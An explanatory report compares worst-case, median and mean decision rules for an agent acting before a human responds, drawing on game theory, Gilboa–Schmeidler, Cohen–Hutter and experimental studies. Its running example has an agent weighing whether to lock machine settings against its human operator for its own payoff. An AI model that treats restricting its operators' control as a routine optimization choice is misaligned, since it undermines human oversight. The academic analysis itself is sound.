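# Worst-Case, Median or Mean: What an Agent Should Assume About Human Responses, Given How Far Their Interests Align

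## The choice an agent faces when a human will respond

An agent often has to act before it knows how a human will respond. The agent here is the party that chooses first, whether a program, a robot or another person, and its result depends on what the human does next. Decision theory (the study of choice under uncertainty) and game theory (the study of choices that affect one another) supply several rules for this situation. The agent can plan for the worst plausible response, plan for the median one, or average over everything the human might do. Another idea is that the agent should choose among these rules based on past dealings with the human, so that it is less cautious with someone whose interests have aligned with its own.

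An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. An agent is about to run a job on a machine it shares with a human operator. It can lock the settings (Guarded), leave the usual controls in place (Routine) or give the operator full control (Open). The operator may then oppose the job, ignore it or help it, with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The table gives the agent's payoffs.

| Action | Human opposes (0.1) | Human ignores (0.6) | Human helps (0.3) | Lowest payoff | Median payoff | Mean payoff |
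|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 | 3 |
| Routine | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | **5** | 4.5 |
| Open | −10 | 4 | 14 | −10 | 4 | **5.6** |

Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, the agent chooses the row with the highest minimum payoff, which is Guarded, with 3. Under the median rule, it chooses the row with the highest median payoff. The median is the payoff at which the total probability, added up from the lowest payoff, first reaches one half. For Open, the total is 0.1 at −10 and 0.7 at 4, so the median is 4. Routine has a payoff of 5 nine times in ten, so its median is 5, and the agent chooses Routine. Under the mean rule, the agent multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds up the results for each row, and chooses the row with the highest total. Open's total is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 14 = 5.6, compared with 4.5 for Routine and 3 for Guarded, so the agent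 chooses Open.

The three rules use different amounts of the information in the same table. The worst-case rule ignores the probabilities, so an agent following it would still choose Guarded if the chance of opposition were one in a million. Its choice does depend on which responses it considers possible. If it ruled out opposition, the lowest payoffs would be 3, 5 and 4, and it would choose Routine. The median rule uses the probabilities but not the size of the extremes. If the agent lost 30 instead of 10 from opposition under Open, the median for Open would stay at 4, but the mean would fall to 3.6 and an agent following the mean rule would switch to Routine.

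### The basic terms

The payoffs in the table are utilities, which measure how much a party likes an outcome, not sums of money. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) point out in their textbook *Multiagent Systems* that most people would take a sure payment of nearly a million dollars over an even chance of two million or nothing. An agent that maximizes expected utility would take the gamble if those figures were utilities. The −10 under Open already reflects how bad that loss is for the agent, so the mean rule does not understate it.

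A human model is a probability distribution over human responses. The agent either assumes this distribution or learns it from data. In the example, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The security level is the payoff the worst-case rule guarantees whatever the human does, which is 3 in the example. Choosing at random among the three actions cannot raise it, because Routine and Open both yield less than 3 when the operator opposes.

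The other terms describe how the two sides' utilities relate. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses, as when two players bet a penny on whether their coins will match. In a common-payoff game, both sides have the same utility. The textbook's example is two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules, who need only pick the same side of the road.

Payoff correlation is the Pearson correlation, from −1 to +1, between the agent's and the human's utilities across outcomes. Berg uses such a number in *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games* to move smoothly from zero-sum games at −1, through unrelated payoffs at 0, to identical payoffs at +1. A correlation suits the purpose because utilities have no natural zero or unit, and adding a constant to one side's payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the correlation.

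In two more of the textbook's games, the players' interests are neither fully opposed nor fully aligned. In one, two internet users each choose between software that slows down when the network is congested and software that does not. Each does better with the second, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both pick it than if both pick the first. The payoff correlation is −0.6. In the other game, a husband and wife want to see a film together but disagree about which one, and the correlation is about +0.64. Both correlations are this report's own calculations and count every outcome equally.

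### Why a human response differs from the weather

The same table could describe planning a picnic, with rain, cloud and sun as the columns. But the human operator chooses the column, for reasons that may align or conflict with the agent's goals, whereas the weather does not depend on whether anyone has planned a picnic.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown use an example to show what this changes. Alice can go to a club, go to the cinema or stay at home. On her own, she would get a utility of 100 from the club, 50 from the cinema and 50 from home. Meeting Bob, her nemesis, lowers her utility by 90 at the club and by 40 at the cinema. Meeting Carol, a friend, multiplies her utility from either outing by 1.5. Bob is at the club 60% of the time and Carol 25%, and each is at the cinema the rest of the time. If Alice treats these habits as fixed frequencies, her expected utility is 51.75 for the club, 46.75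 for the cinema and 50 for home, so she goes to the club.

The textbook then asks what happens if Bob also hates Alice and wants to avoid her, while Carol is indifferent to Alice and has a crush on Bob. If both can see where Alice is heading before they set out (own extension of the example), Bob goes to the cinema when Alice goes to the club, Carol follows him, and Alice gets the full 100. If Bob instead enjoys pestering Alice, he goes wherever she goes and Carol follows him, so either outing is worth only 15 and Alice should stay at home. Alice can't rely on past frequencies to choose, because the same frequencies are compatible with both cases. Nor can she rely on Bob's dislike of her as a guide, because in the first case it helps her, since they both want to be apart.

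A human can also adapt to the agent itself. *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* (Azaria, 2022) describes an autonomous car that stops in the middle of a highway whenever it predicts that pedestrians are about to cross. People may then be tempted to cross highways, and children may make the car stop for fun. Data collected before the car was introduced would not include either behavior. An agent that optimizes its actions using such data will tend to expect better results than it gets, which Azaria calls overestimation bias.

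The operator's reasons matter just as much in the running example. If the operator sees the agent's action and has a utility exactly opposed to the agent's, Open is certain to bring −10 and Routine brings 0, so the figure of 0.1 for opposition was wrong. Guarded is then the best choice, and the worst-case rule correctly predicts the operator's response. If the operator instead shares the agent's utility, Open brings 14. This is higher than both the median and the mean of the row, so assuming either one is too pessimistic when the two share a utility.

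In few real interactions are the parties' interests fully opposed or fully shared. Azaria doubts that even a duel with pistols is zero-sum, since either party may fail to show up, give up or merely wound the other, and he notes that married couples share some goals and not others. A website's chatbot helps its user and also tries to sell a product. For such mixed cases, Azaria briefly proposes, without developing the idea, that the agent draw on several models of the human. It may assume the response that is worst for itself, but if past interaction suggests that the two utilities are highly correlated, it can be less conservative and assume "some median or mean case" instead. Leonid Hurwicz's weighting of the worst case against the best is another approach. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who delegates to an AI, and in that model such weights can represent the probabilities that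 the AI is misaligned or aligned.

Evidence about interests may be a reason to change the agent's model of the human but not its decision rule. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, worked out what follows for game theory if probabilities are a player's own degrees of belief. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, summarizes their position as holding that each player should maximize expected utility given the probabilities he assigns to the others' moves, and that no principle of rationality determines those probabilities. On this view, whether the other players are rational is an empirical question.

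On that view the mean rule is always the right one, and it can be cautious enough on its own. If ignoring stays twice as likely as helping in the running example and only the probability of opposition varies, the mean rule selects Open while that probability is below about 0.19, Routine from there to 0.4, and Guarded above 0.4 (own calculation). An agent with a bad history with this operator would assign opposition a high probability, so the mean rule would lead it to the same action as the worst-case rule.

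Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected that this approach ignores the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. The objection has some force here, because a count of past responses doesn't show why the human responded that way, and the Alice example shows how much the reasons can matter. But a supporter of the mean rule can include the reasons in the human model by giving each action its own probabilities for what the human does next. The remaining reason to change the rule is distrust of the model, because an agent that has little data, or fears that the human will adapt, may not want to risk −10 when the choice depends on whether a probability is 0.1 or 0.2.

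### Average response and average payoff

Azaria's phrase "assume the mean case" can be read in two ways, which can give very different numbers. The agent might work out the average human response and choose the action that does best against it, or it might work out the payoff from every response and average those payoffs.

Suppose a robot brings a part to a workbench at minute 5 and leaves within the minute (own example). The human arrives at minute 1 with probability 0.3, at minute 5 with probability 0.4 and at minute 9 with probability 0.3, and never waits. A handover is worth 10 and a missed one 0. The mean and median arrival times are both minute 5, and the plan earns 10 if the human arrives then. But the plan's mean payoff is only 4 and its median payoff is 0, because the robot and the human miss each other with probability 0.6.

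The gap arises because the payoff is not linear in the response. An early arrival and a late one can average out to an on-time arrival, but both result in missed handovers, which lower the payoff. Planning for the average human hides these losses, and it can also mean planning for a response that nobody gives. For example, if half of all people pass a robot on the left and half on the right, their average path leads straight into the robot.

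In the running example, calculating an average response requires assigning a number to each column. If opposing is −1, ignoring is 0 and helping is +1, the average response is +0.2, a fifth of the way from ignoring to helping. The payoffs at that point are 3 for Guarded, 5 for Routine and 6 for Open, while the true mean payoffs are 3, 4.5 and 5.6. Open is the best choice either way, but using the average response overstates the payoffs of both risky actions, Routine and Open, because opposition lowers the agent's payoff more than help raises it.

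The two readings agree for the median here. The median response is to ignore, and the payoffs in that column, 3, 5 and 4, are also the median payoffs. The readings agree whenever the agent's payoff in each row never falls as the human moves from opposing towards helping. The example of the robot at the workbench does not meet this condition, because the robot's payoff rises and then falls as the human arrives later.

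Economists who write about median rules mean the second reading. *Quantile preferences*, which Charles Manski introduced in 1988, rank actions by a chosen point in the distribution of their results, and the median is the halfway point. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) defines them by replacing the expectation in expected utility with a quantile. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) distinguishes between lower and upper medians, which matters in small tables. If the probability is split evenly between 0 and 10, the lower median is 0 and the upper median is 10, and the agent has to choose one. Counting up from the lowest result until the total probability reaches one half, as above, gives the lower median.

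Ranking options by quantiles instead of expected utility also reduces how much the agent must know about its own utilities. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) explains that a ranking by quantiles survives any rescaling that keeps outcomes in the same order, whereas a ranking by expected utility also depends on the distances between outcomes. An agent that knows only that 14 is better than 5 can apply the median rule, but to apply the mean rule it must also know how much better. From here on, "mean rule" and "median rule" refer to the mean and median of the payoffs.

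### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent can tell from a human's past behaviour how closely their interests align. Azaria himself warns that people may not fully know their own utility function, and may hide it to get better treatment from the agent. An operator who has helped fifty times may share the agent's aims, or may have been waiting for full control.

There is also a dispute about which mistake is worse. Choosing Guarded loses 11 compared with Open if the operator would have helped, and choosing Open loses 13 compared with Guarded if the operator opposes. These losses are close, so the better choice depends mostly on how likely each response is. In other cases, one loss may be a hundred times the other. Rules such as minimax regret, which keeps the largest such loss as small as possible, start by comparing these losses.

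Finally, Guarded secures the agent's security level of 3 every time by locking the settings, which makes the operator's response irrelevant. An agent that always chooses it therefore learns very little about what the operator would have done with the settings unlocked.

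## The case for planning against the worst response

The worst-case rule comes from zero-sum games such as matching pennies. In this bet, the agent and the human each choose which side of a coin to show, and the agent wins if the sides match. If the agent always shows heads, the human can notice and win every round by showing tails. If the agent tosses its coin instead, its expected payoff is 0 whatever the human does. The human can also toss, which limits the agent's expected payoff to 0 whatever the agent does.

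John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two limits meet in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. Write p for the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions, q for the human's probabilities, and u(p, q) for the agent's expected payoff. His minimax theorem is then:

max over p of [min over q of u(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of u(p, q)]

The left side is the agent's security level. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the human can hold an agent that knows q and plays the best reply to it. Both sides equal the same value, v. The agent can guarantee itself at least v, and a human who profits from the agent's losses can prevent it from getting more. Against such a human, no plan has a higher expected payoff than the maximin plan, and many have a lower one.

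Randomizing helps only if the human can't see the result before responding. An agent that tosses its coin and shows it first loses a penny every round. When the human sees the action first, the agent can guarantee only the highest of the row minimums.

### From opponents to unknown probabilities

Between 1939 and 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald extended the rule to decisions with no opponent. In his model the decision-maker chooses first, and then a second player called nature, who knows the choice, picks the state that is worst for the decision-maker. Wald's model doesn't require believing that nature is hostile. It lets someone who has no probabilities rank options by their lowest payoffs. The model fits a human response better than it fits the weather, because the human does move second and may be hostile.

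Wald's rule cannot use partial knowledge, though. An agent may not know the probability of opposition but still be confident that it is below 20%. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives a rule for this case. The agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of one, calculates each action's expected utility under every distribution, and ranks the actions by their lowest expected utility.

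The next table applies this to the running example (own calculation). The agent allows any probability of opposition up to a limit and assumes that ignoring is twice as likely as helping. Each entry is the lowest expected payoff over the set of probabilities the agent allows.

| Highest probability of opposition allowed | Guarded | Routine | Open | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3 | 4.25 | **4.73** | Open |
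| 0.20 | 3 | **4** | 3.87 | Routine |
| 0.50 | **3** | 2.5 | −1.33 | Guarded |
| 1.00 | **3** | 0 | −10 | Guarded |

The last row is Wald's rule, which becomes the mean rule if the set contains only one distribution. A larger set therefore means the agent trusts its human model less, and the agent can be cautious without treating a one-in-a-million response as certain.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One of the two most important is what they call uncertainty aversion. Suppose one bet pays 10 if the operator helps and another pays 10 if the operator doesn't, and the agent knows only that the probability of help is between 0.3 and 0.7 (own example). Each bet's lowest expected payoff is 3. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets gives an expected payoff of 5 whatever the operator does. An uncertainty-averse agent may prefer the toss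 to both bets, which an agent that assigns a single probability to help can't do.

The other condition is certainty-independence. An agent that prefers one option to another must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same sure payoff. Standard expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any option, sure or not. The weaker condition leaves room for hedging, because an uncertain payoff can offset a risk, as the two bets do for each other, but a sure payoff can't. Gilboa and Schmeidler also show that the agent's preferences determine a unique closed and convex set of distributions, unless the agent is indifferent among all options.

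A later paper, *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, distinguishes two kinds of choice that such an agent makes. Choosing one option over another is objectively rational if the first option's expected utility is at least as high as the second's under every distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if its minimum expected utility is at least as high. In the running example, suppose the probability of opposition is between 0.05 and 0.20. Routine beats Guarded throughout that range, so nobody who accepts the range could object to choosing Routine over Guarded. But Open beats Routine at 0.05, by 6.47 to 4.75, and is slightly behind at 0.20. The agent picks Routine over Open only because it goes by the minimum, and someone else could reasonably accept the same range and pick Open.

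### What the rule asks of the agent

Supporters of the worst-case rule also make practical arguments, several of which appear in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026). The paper compares the rule with Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. An agent can find its maximin strategy from its own payoffs, without knowing the human's payoffs as it would need to for a Nash equilibrium. It treats the human's payoffs as the exact opposite of its own, so it can calculate a security level in any game, zero-sum or not.

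The calculation is also easy. The agent chooses the probability of each action to maximize a guaranteed payoff v, on condition that its expected payoff is at least v against each human response. These conditions are linear, so a linear program solves the problem efficiently even for large tables. By contrast, Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that no known algorithm finds mixed-strategy Nash equilibria quickly in every case, even with two players. If the agent considers only unmixed actions, it needs to know only the order of its payoffs, and a maximin action always exists, whereas an unmixed equilibrium may not.

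The most important argument for planning against the worst response is that it doesn't use a model of the human, so errors in such a model can't lower the guarantee. The agent can be wrong about the operator's habits or motives and still be guaranteed 3 from Guarded. The guarantee can fail only if the agent misjudges its own payoffs or overlooks a possible response.

An equilibrium strategy gives no such protection, because it depends on the other player choosing the matching strategy. Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe a game with two pure-strategy equilibria. One gives the first player 4 and the second 2, and the other gives them 3 and 5. If the players aim for different equilibria, both get 0. If each picks one at random, they average 1.75 each, less than the 2 that either could have guaranteed alone.

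An older game, from John Harsanyi in 1964, has one equilibrium and no coordination problem. The equilibrium gives the players 1.5 and 1.6, which are their security levels, the most each can guarantee whatever the other does. The first player can guarantee 1.5 with a maximin strategy, but the equilibrium strategy yields only 0.4 if the other player departs from the equilibrium. Robert Aumann, another game theorist, wrote in 1985 that he could hardly see why players would use equilibrium strategies in games like this.

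### Which responses count as plausible

Few people would plan for anything a human could do, so the advice is usually to plan for the worst *plausible* response. That can mean at least three things, which lead to different choices.

The simplest set contains every possible response and needs no probabilities. But a large enough set makes the rule useless. Suppose the operator could also smash the machine, giving the agent a payoff of −50 whichever action it has chosen (own example). All three actions now have a lowest payoff of −50, so the worst-case rule no longer favors Guarded over the others. An agent has to exclude some responses before the rule can help it, and the rule doesn't specify which.

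A second approach excludes every response below a probability threshold. With a threshold of 5% in the running example, opposition is still included because its probability is 10%, and the agent chooses Guarded. With a threshold of 15%, opposition is excluded and the agent chooses Routine. The threshold ignores how bad a response is, so a response with a probability of 4% is excluded whether the loss would be 10 or 10,000. The result also depends on how finely the agent divides the responses. If the agent lists ten kinds of opposition at 1% each, a 5% threshold excludes them all, although their combined probability is still 10%. Keeping the most likely responses until they add up to, say, 95% partly avoids this, since ten responses at 1% can't all fall in the last 5%. With either method, the agent now relies on its human model, and the guarantee no longer holds if that model is wrong.

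The third set consists of models of the environment instead of responses. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an idealized learning agent that starts with a large collection of these models, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. At each step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. When β is 0.95, they call the agent 95% pessimistic.

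This set shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose an agent has three models of the operator: a cooperative one who opposes 5% of jobs, a mixed one who opposes 15%, and a hostile one who opposes 60%, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (own example, simplified to one job at a time). At β = 0.95 the agent has to include all three. Under the hostile model, Routine is worth only 2 and Open about −3, so the agent chooses Guarded, its most cautious action. If it then sees no opposition in two jobs on the usual controls, the hostile model's probability falls to 4.6% and the model drops out of the set. Under the remaining two, Open has the highest minimum, 4.73, so the agent switches to its riskiest action. The switch takes four jobs without opposition at β = 0.99, and seven at 0.999. With so few models, even a β that looks very cautious may not delay the switch much.

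The agent's choice is harder to change when the worrying model predicts the same history as the reassuring one. Suppose a fourth model describes an operator who behaves exactly like the cooperative one until given full control, and then always opposes. This waiting model has a prior probability of 3%, the cooperative model keeps its 50%, and the other two share the rest. Routine jobs can't distinguish the waiting operator from the cooperative one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 3 to 50 however many jobs there are. After a long run of quiet jobs, the waiting model has a probability of about 5.7% and the cooperative one 94.3%. An agent with β = 0.98 never drops the waiting model from its set during such a run, and it chooses Routine because that model gives Open a payoff of −10. An agent with β = 0.9 eventually drops the waiting model and chooses Open.

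Cohen and Hutter build their main safety result on models of this kind. For any event that has never happened, they consider a model that matches the true environment until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. An agent that keeps this model in its set will avoid causing the event or hand the decision to a human mentor. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own decision, where w is the model's prior probability. If w is 3%, the bound is 33% at β = 0.98 and about 97% at β = 0.999 (own calculation). The designers don't have to foresee or describe the event, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

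A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so it needs the mentor to learn from. It tends to defer to the mentor when, under a model drawn from its current beliefs, the mentor could do much better than the agent's own cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

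These proofs assume that the agent's collection of models includes the true environment. The full calculation is also intractable, so maximin loses the computational advantage it has on a small table. The agent ignores models with too little probability, whatever they predict, and averages within each model it keeps. If the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand under every model, the agent multiplies the loss by a thousandth, as the mean rule does. This gives up some protection against unlikely disasters, but it avoids the paralysis of planning for everything. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 finding that maximizing the worst possible return did more harm than good.

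### When both sides plan for the worst

Critics of caution often complain that it forgoes payoffs whenever both sides could gain. In the 1950s, the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman gave an evolutionary version of this argument, in which people or firms whose rules don't maximize their returns lose out to those whose rules do. Hargreaves Heap and Seven tested the idea by pairing maximin players with players who use Nash equilibrium strategies. Their first game is symmetric, with three actions. The table gives a player's own payoff.

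| Own action | Other plays x | Other plays y | Other plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each. The maximin strategy never uses x, which may yield 0, and mixes y and z with probabilities 5/8 and 3/8. It guarantees 5.5, compared with 2.5 for the Nash strategy.

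| Player's rule | Against a Nash player | Against a maximin player |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5.75 | 5.625 |
| Maximin | 5.75 | **6.125** |

Two maximin players get 6.125 each, compared with 5.75 for two Nash players, and a maximin player who meets a Nash player also does slightly better. A few maximin players would therefore spread through a population of Nash players, but Nash players could not invade a population of maximin players.

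Two maximin players earn more than they would in equilibrium because each guards against an enemy, and the other player isn't one. The maximin strategy earns 5.5 against x, 6.5 against y and 5.5 against z, so an enemy would play x or z. A fellow maximin player, who is looking after their own safety, plays y five times in eight, and y happens to be the action that helps the first player most. The first player therefore averages 5/8 × 6.5 + 3/8 × 5.5 = 6.125. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other's three actions equally good, at 5.75 each, which removes any reason to switch but doesn't make the payoffs high.

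Maximin is not the best reply to a maximin player. Always choosing y against one would earn 7.625, which is 1.5 more than the 6.125 each player gets when both play maximin, and the maximin player's payoff would rise to 6.5 (own calculation). The result also requires the players to choose at the same time. If a human could see the agent's action first, the most the agent could guarantee itself would be 4, by playing y. A human who maximized their own payoff would reply with x, and the agent would get exactly 4.

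In another of their games, even a player who exploits a maximin opponent as well as possible gets only 7, while the opponent gets 8. Maximin's advantage is easier to understand in an example about arms. Two sides divide their resources between weapons and production, and each side's share of the total output depends on its weapons. In equilibrium, each spends half its resources on weapons. A maximin player plans for a fully armed opponent. Extra weapons would gain little against such an opponent, so the player spends only about 41%. When both sides do this, each gets about 17% more than in equilibrium.

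These examples could be oddities, so Hargreaves Heap and Seven ask how many actions a game must have for such a result to be possible. They compare outcomes by strict Pareto dominance, meaning that both players do better. They prove that mutual maximin can strictly dominate every Nash equilibrium, and still do so after small changes in the payoffs, exactly when both players have at least two actions and at least one of them has three or more. Mutual maximin can never dominate every equilibrium in a game with two actions each. In Chicken, for example, it gives both players 2, which is more than the 4/3 each gets in the mixed equilibrium, but one player gets 4 in each of the other two equilibria. Nearly all the familiar teaching games are this size, which may explain some of maximin's poor reputation.

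The theorem shows that the advantage is possible, not that it is common. A further proof shows that as many games favor maximin as favor Nash, but only in the sense that a short line has as many points as a long one. The paper's count of small games is more useful. Of 56,000 symmetric games with three actions, strictly ranked payoffs and at least one unmixed equilibrium, mutual maximin strictly dominates all the unmixed equilibria in 1.83%, and some equilibrium strictly dominates mutual maximin in 54.25%. In games with only one unmixed equilibrium, the two rules agree about 73% of the time, maximin is strictly better for both players in about 4% of games, and Nash is strictly better for both in about 23%.

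Whether mutual maximin gives players more than equilibrium can depend on payoffs that affect nobody's incentives. If a player receives an extra amount that depends only on what the other player does, neither player's best replies change, so the equilibria stay the same. But by changing such amounts in their first game, Hargreaves Heap and Seven lower the payoff from mutual maximin from 6 to 5, while the equilibrium payoff stays at 5.25. Mutual caution works well when the actions that protect one player also happen to benefit the other, and the worst-case rule does nothing to ensure this.

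### Unlikely responses and self-defeating ones

The main objection to the rule is that it ignores how unlikely the worst response is and how much the human would lose by choosing it, both of which an agent often knows. In the earlier example, where the chance of opposition is one in a million, Open would have a mean payoff of about 7.33, so an agent that stuck to Guarded would give up more than 4 per job to avoid a loss it would almost never suffer.

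Planning against the worst response can do badly when interests align, as a common-payoff game shows. An agent and a human each choose between two actions. If both choose the first they get 4 each, if both choose the second they get 2 each, and otherwise they get nothing. The maximin strategy is to choose the first action a third of the time, which guarantees an average of 4/3. If both use it, they average exactly 4/3, which is less than they would get by coordinating on either action. Maximin prepares the agent for a human who wants the plan to fail. That fits a zero-sum game, where the response that hurts the agent most is also the one the human prefers, and this is why the minimax theorem can justify maximin there. In the common-payoff game, the human would lose as much as the agent from that response, and so has every reason to avoid it.

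Defenders of the rule reply that probabilities about people are often too unreliable to act on. Suppose an operator has opposed two jobs out of twenty. The obvious estimate of how often they oppose jobs is 10%, but an operator who opposes 20% of jobs, enough to move the mean rule from Open to Routine, would have a record at least that good about one time in five (own calculation). More data would narrow the range if the operator's behavior stayed the same. But people change, react to the agent's conduct, and may behave well only while watched.

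This reply is a good reason not to rely on a single number, but a weaker reason to ignore all the numbers. An agent that can't tell 10% from 20% may still be able to rule out 90%, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule lets it do so. Even if its estimates of frequencies are unreliable, the agent may know from the situation itself whether the human would lose from the worst response, as in the game of shared payoffs. A defender can answer that the worst response doesn't require a motive. A well-meaning operator may misread a display or press the wrong key, and Guarded protects the agent from that as well as from sabotage. But such mistakes happen at some rate regardless of the operator's interests, and an agent can often estimate that rate more easily than it can guess hidden intentions.

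## The case for planning on the average or the median response

An agent that can estimate how often people press the wrong button can put that rate into its human model and average over it. The mean rule thus handles mistakes the same way it handles motives. Its supporters also argue more generally that any agent with consistent preferences already behaves as if it were maximizing a mean.

### Expected utility and the human model it needs

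John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this argument in the 1940s. They considered an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). If it ranks B between A and C, it considers some mixture of A and C as good as B (continuity). If it prefers A to B, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery (independence). Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if each outcome can be assigned a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

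Independence is the condition that people most often dispute. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's online essay *Median utility rather than mean?* (2015), Alex Mennen gave an example of a violation. A diner orders ice cream instead of cake. The waiter then mentions a 50% chance that the kitchen has run out of both, and the diner switches to cake. The switch is odd because the news affects both desserts equally.

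The median rule can lead to the same kind of switch in the running example (own calculation). Suppose there is a 40% chance that a different job, worth 20 to the agent, takes over the machine regardless of the agent's settings. Open now yields −10 with probability 0.06, 4 with 0.36, 14 with 0.18 and 20 with 0.40, so its median rises from 4 to 14. Routine's median stays at 5. The agent therefore switches from Routine to Open, and if it learns that the other job isn't coming, it wants to switch back. Under the mean rule, the order of the actions doesn't change, because each new mean is 60% of the old one plus 8.

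Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, an assumption that suits roulette better than human responses. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped this assumption. He started from preferences among acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world, and showed that preferences satisfying his conditions imply both a utility for each outcome and a single probability distribution over the states. An agent that satisfies these conditions acts as if it had a precise human model, even if it has never interacted with the human. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty-averse agent, which may prefer a coin toss between two bets to either bet, doesn't satisfy them.

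Savage's states can't depend on what the agent does, but human responses usually do. One solution is to treat the operator's plan as the state, where a plan specifies a response to each of the three actions. With three possible responses to each action, there are 27 plans, but to calculate the means the agent needs only the probabilities of opposing, ignoring and helping after each action.

Neither theorem requires those probabilities to be accurate. An agent that was certain every operator wanted to help could satisfy all the conditions and still lose 10 on job after job. The arguments show how an agent should use a model of people once it has one, so the practical case for the mean rule depends on how well such models predict what people do.

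### Rational and noisily rational humans

The simplest model is a perfectly rational human, who always picks the option with the highest expected utility for themselves. If the human sees the agent's action first, this model predicts one response to each action, apart from ties. If both choose at once, the agent also has to predict what the human expects it to do, and the usual approach is to assume that both play a Nash equilibrium.

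A noisily rational human picks better options more often but not always. For two options, A and B, the usual formula is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[U(A) − U(B)]))

U is the human's expected utility from an option, and η measures how reliably the human picks the better one. At η = 0 the human chooses at random, and as η grows the human approaches perfect rationality. If one option's expected utility is 2 higher than the other's, the human chooses it 73% of the time at η = 0.5 and 88% of the time at η = 1. Mistakes become rarer as the difference in utility grows. With more than two options, the human chooses each with probability proportional to e^(ηU). Researchers also use the formula in reverse to infer what people want from what they choose.

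The running example's probabilities fit this model. Suppose that, compared with opposing the job, the operator values ignoring it 1.79 more and helping 1.10 more. At η = 1, the formula gives probabilities of 0.1 for opposing, 0.6 for ignoring and 0.3 for helping. At η = 2, the probability of opposition falls to about 2%, and the agent still chooses Open. At η = 0, each response has a probability of one third, and the mean rule selects Routine, whose mean is 3.33, against 3 for Guarded and 2.67 for Open (own calculation). The operator's preferences are the same in all three cases, so an agent may need to be more careful with someone who shares its aims but makes many mistakes.

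### How well the models predict people

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far of how people play simple games they haven't seen before. They generated 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player and collected 93,460 decisions. Each participant played 20 games, with a new partner each time and no feedback between games, so they couldn't learn or build a reputation.

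In one of the games that a model has to predict, a player chooses row A or B while the other player chooses C or D. A pays the row player 17 against C and 30 against D, and B pays 34 against C and 15 against D. A player who assumes the other picks at random, whom economists call level 1, expects almost the same from A (23.5) as from B (24.5). But the other player gets 20 from C and 7 from D if the row is A, and 2 from either if the row is B. A player who takes this into account, whom economists call level 2, expects C and chooses B, which then pays twice as much as A.

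The researchers scored each model on a scale where random guessing is 0% and a neural network trained on the same data is 100%. The third column is this report's calculation from squared errors in the 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues. It shows roughly how far each prediction was from the share of people who chose a given row.

| Model of the human | Score | Typical error in percentage points |
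|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0% | 30 |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | 40 |
| Level 1, noisy, averse to risk | 82% | 15 |
| Level 2, with noise that varies by game | 96% | 10 |
| Neural network | 100% | 9 |

The equilibrium prediction has a larger squared error than guessing. It is still somewhat informative because it tends to be in the right direction, but it often gives a choice a 0 or 100% chance when people are divided. An agent that used it to predict people would be far too confident. Adding noise, a little risk aversion and one step of reasoning removes most of the error.

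The rest of the improvement comes mainly from letting the noise vary between games. People made more mistakes in games that required more steps of reasoning or had very unequal payoffs, and fewer in games with an equilibrium that gave both players their highest possible payoff. This last result matters for an agent whose interests align with the human's, because people seem easier to predict when one outcome is best for both players. However, two more general measures dropped out of the analysis in the preprint: whether the players' rankings of outcomes were perfectly aligned or opposed, and how far the game was from zero-sum. The remaining features explained only about a third of the variation in noise.

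These models predict what share of a group will choose each row, and about 39 people played each game. An agent that works with one operator needs the probabilities of that operator's choices, which may be very different. The participants were also strangers playing for a bonus of at most 50 cents, with nothing to gain from treating a partner well.

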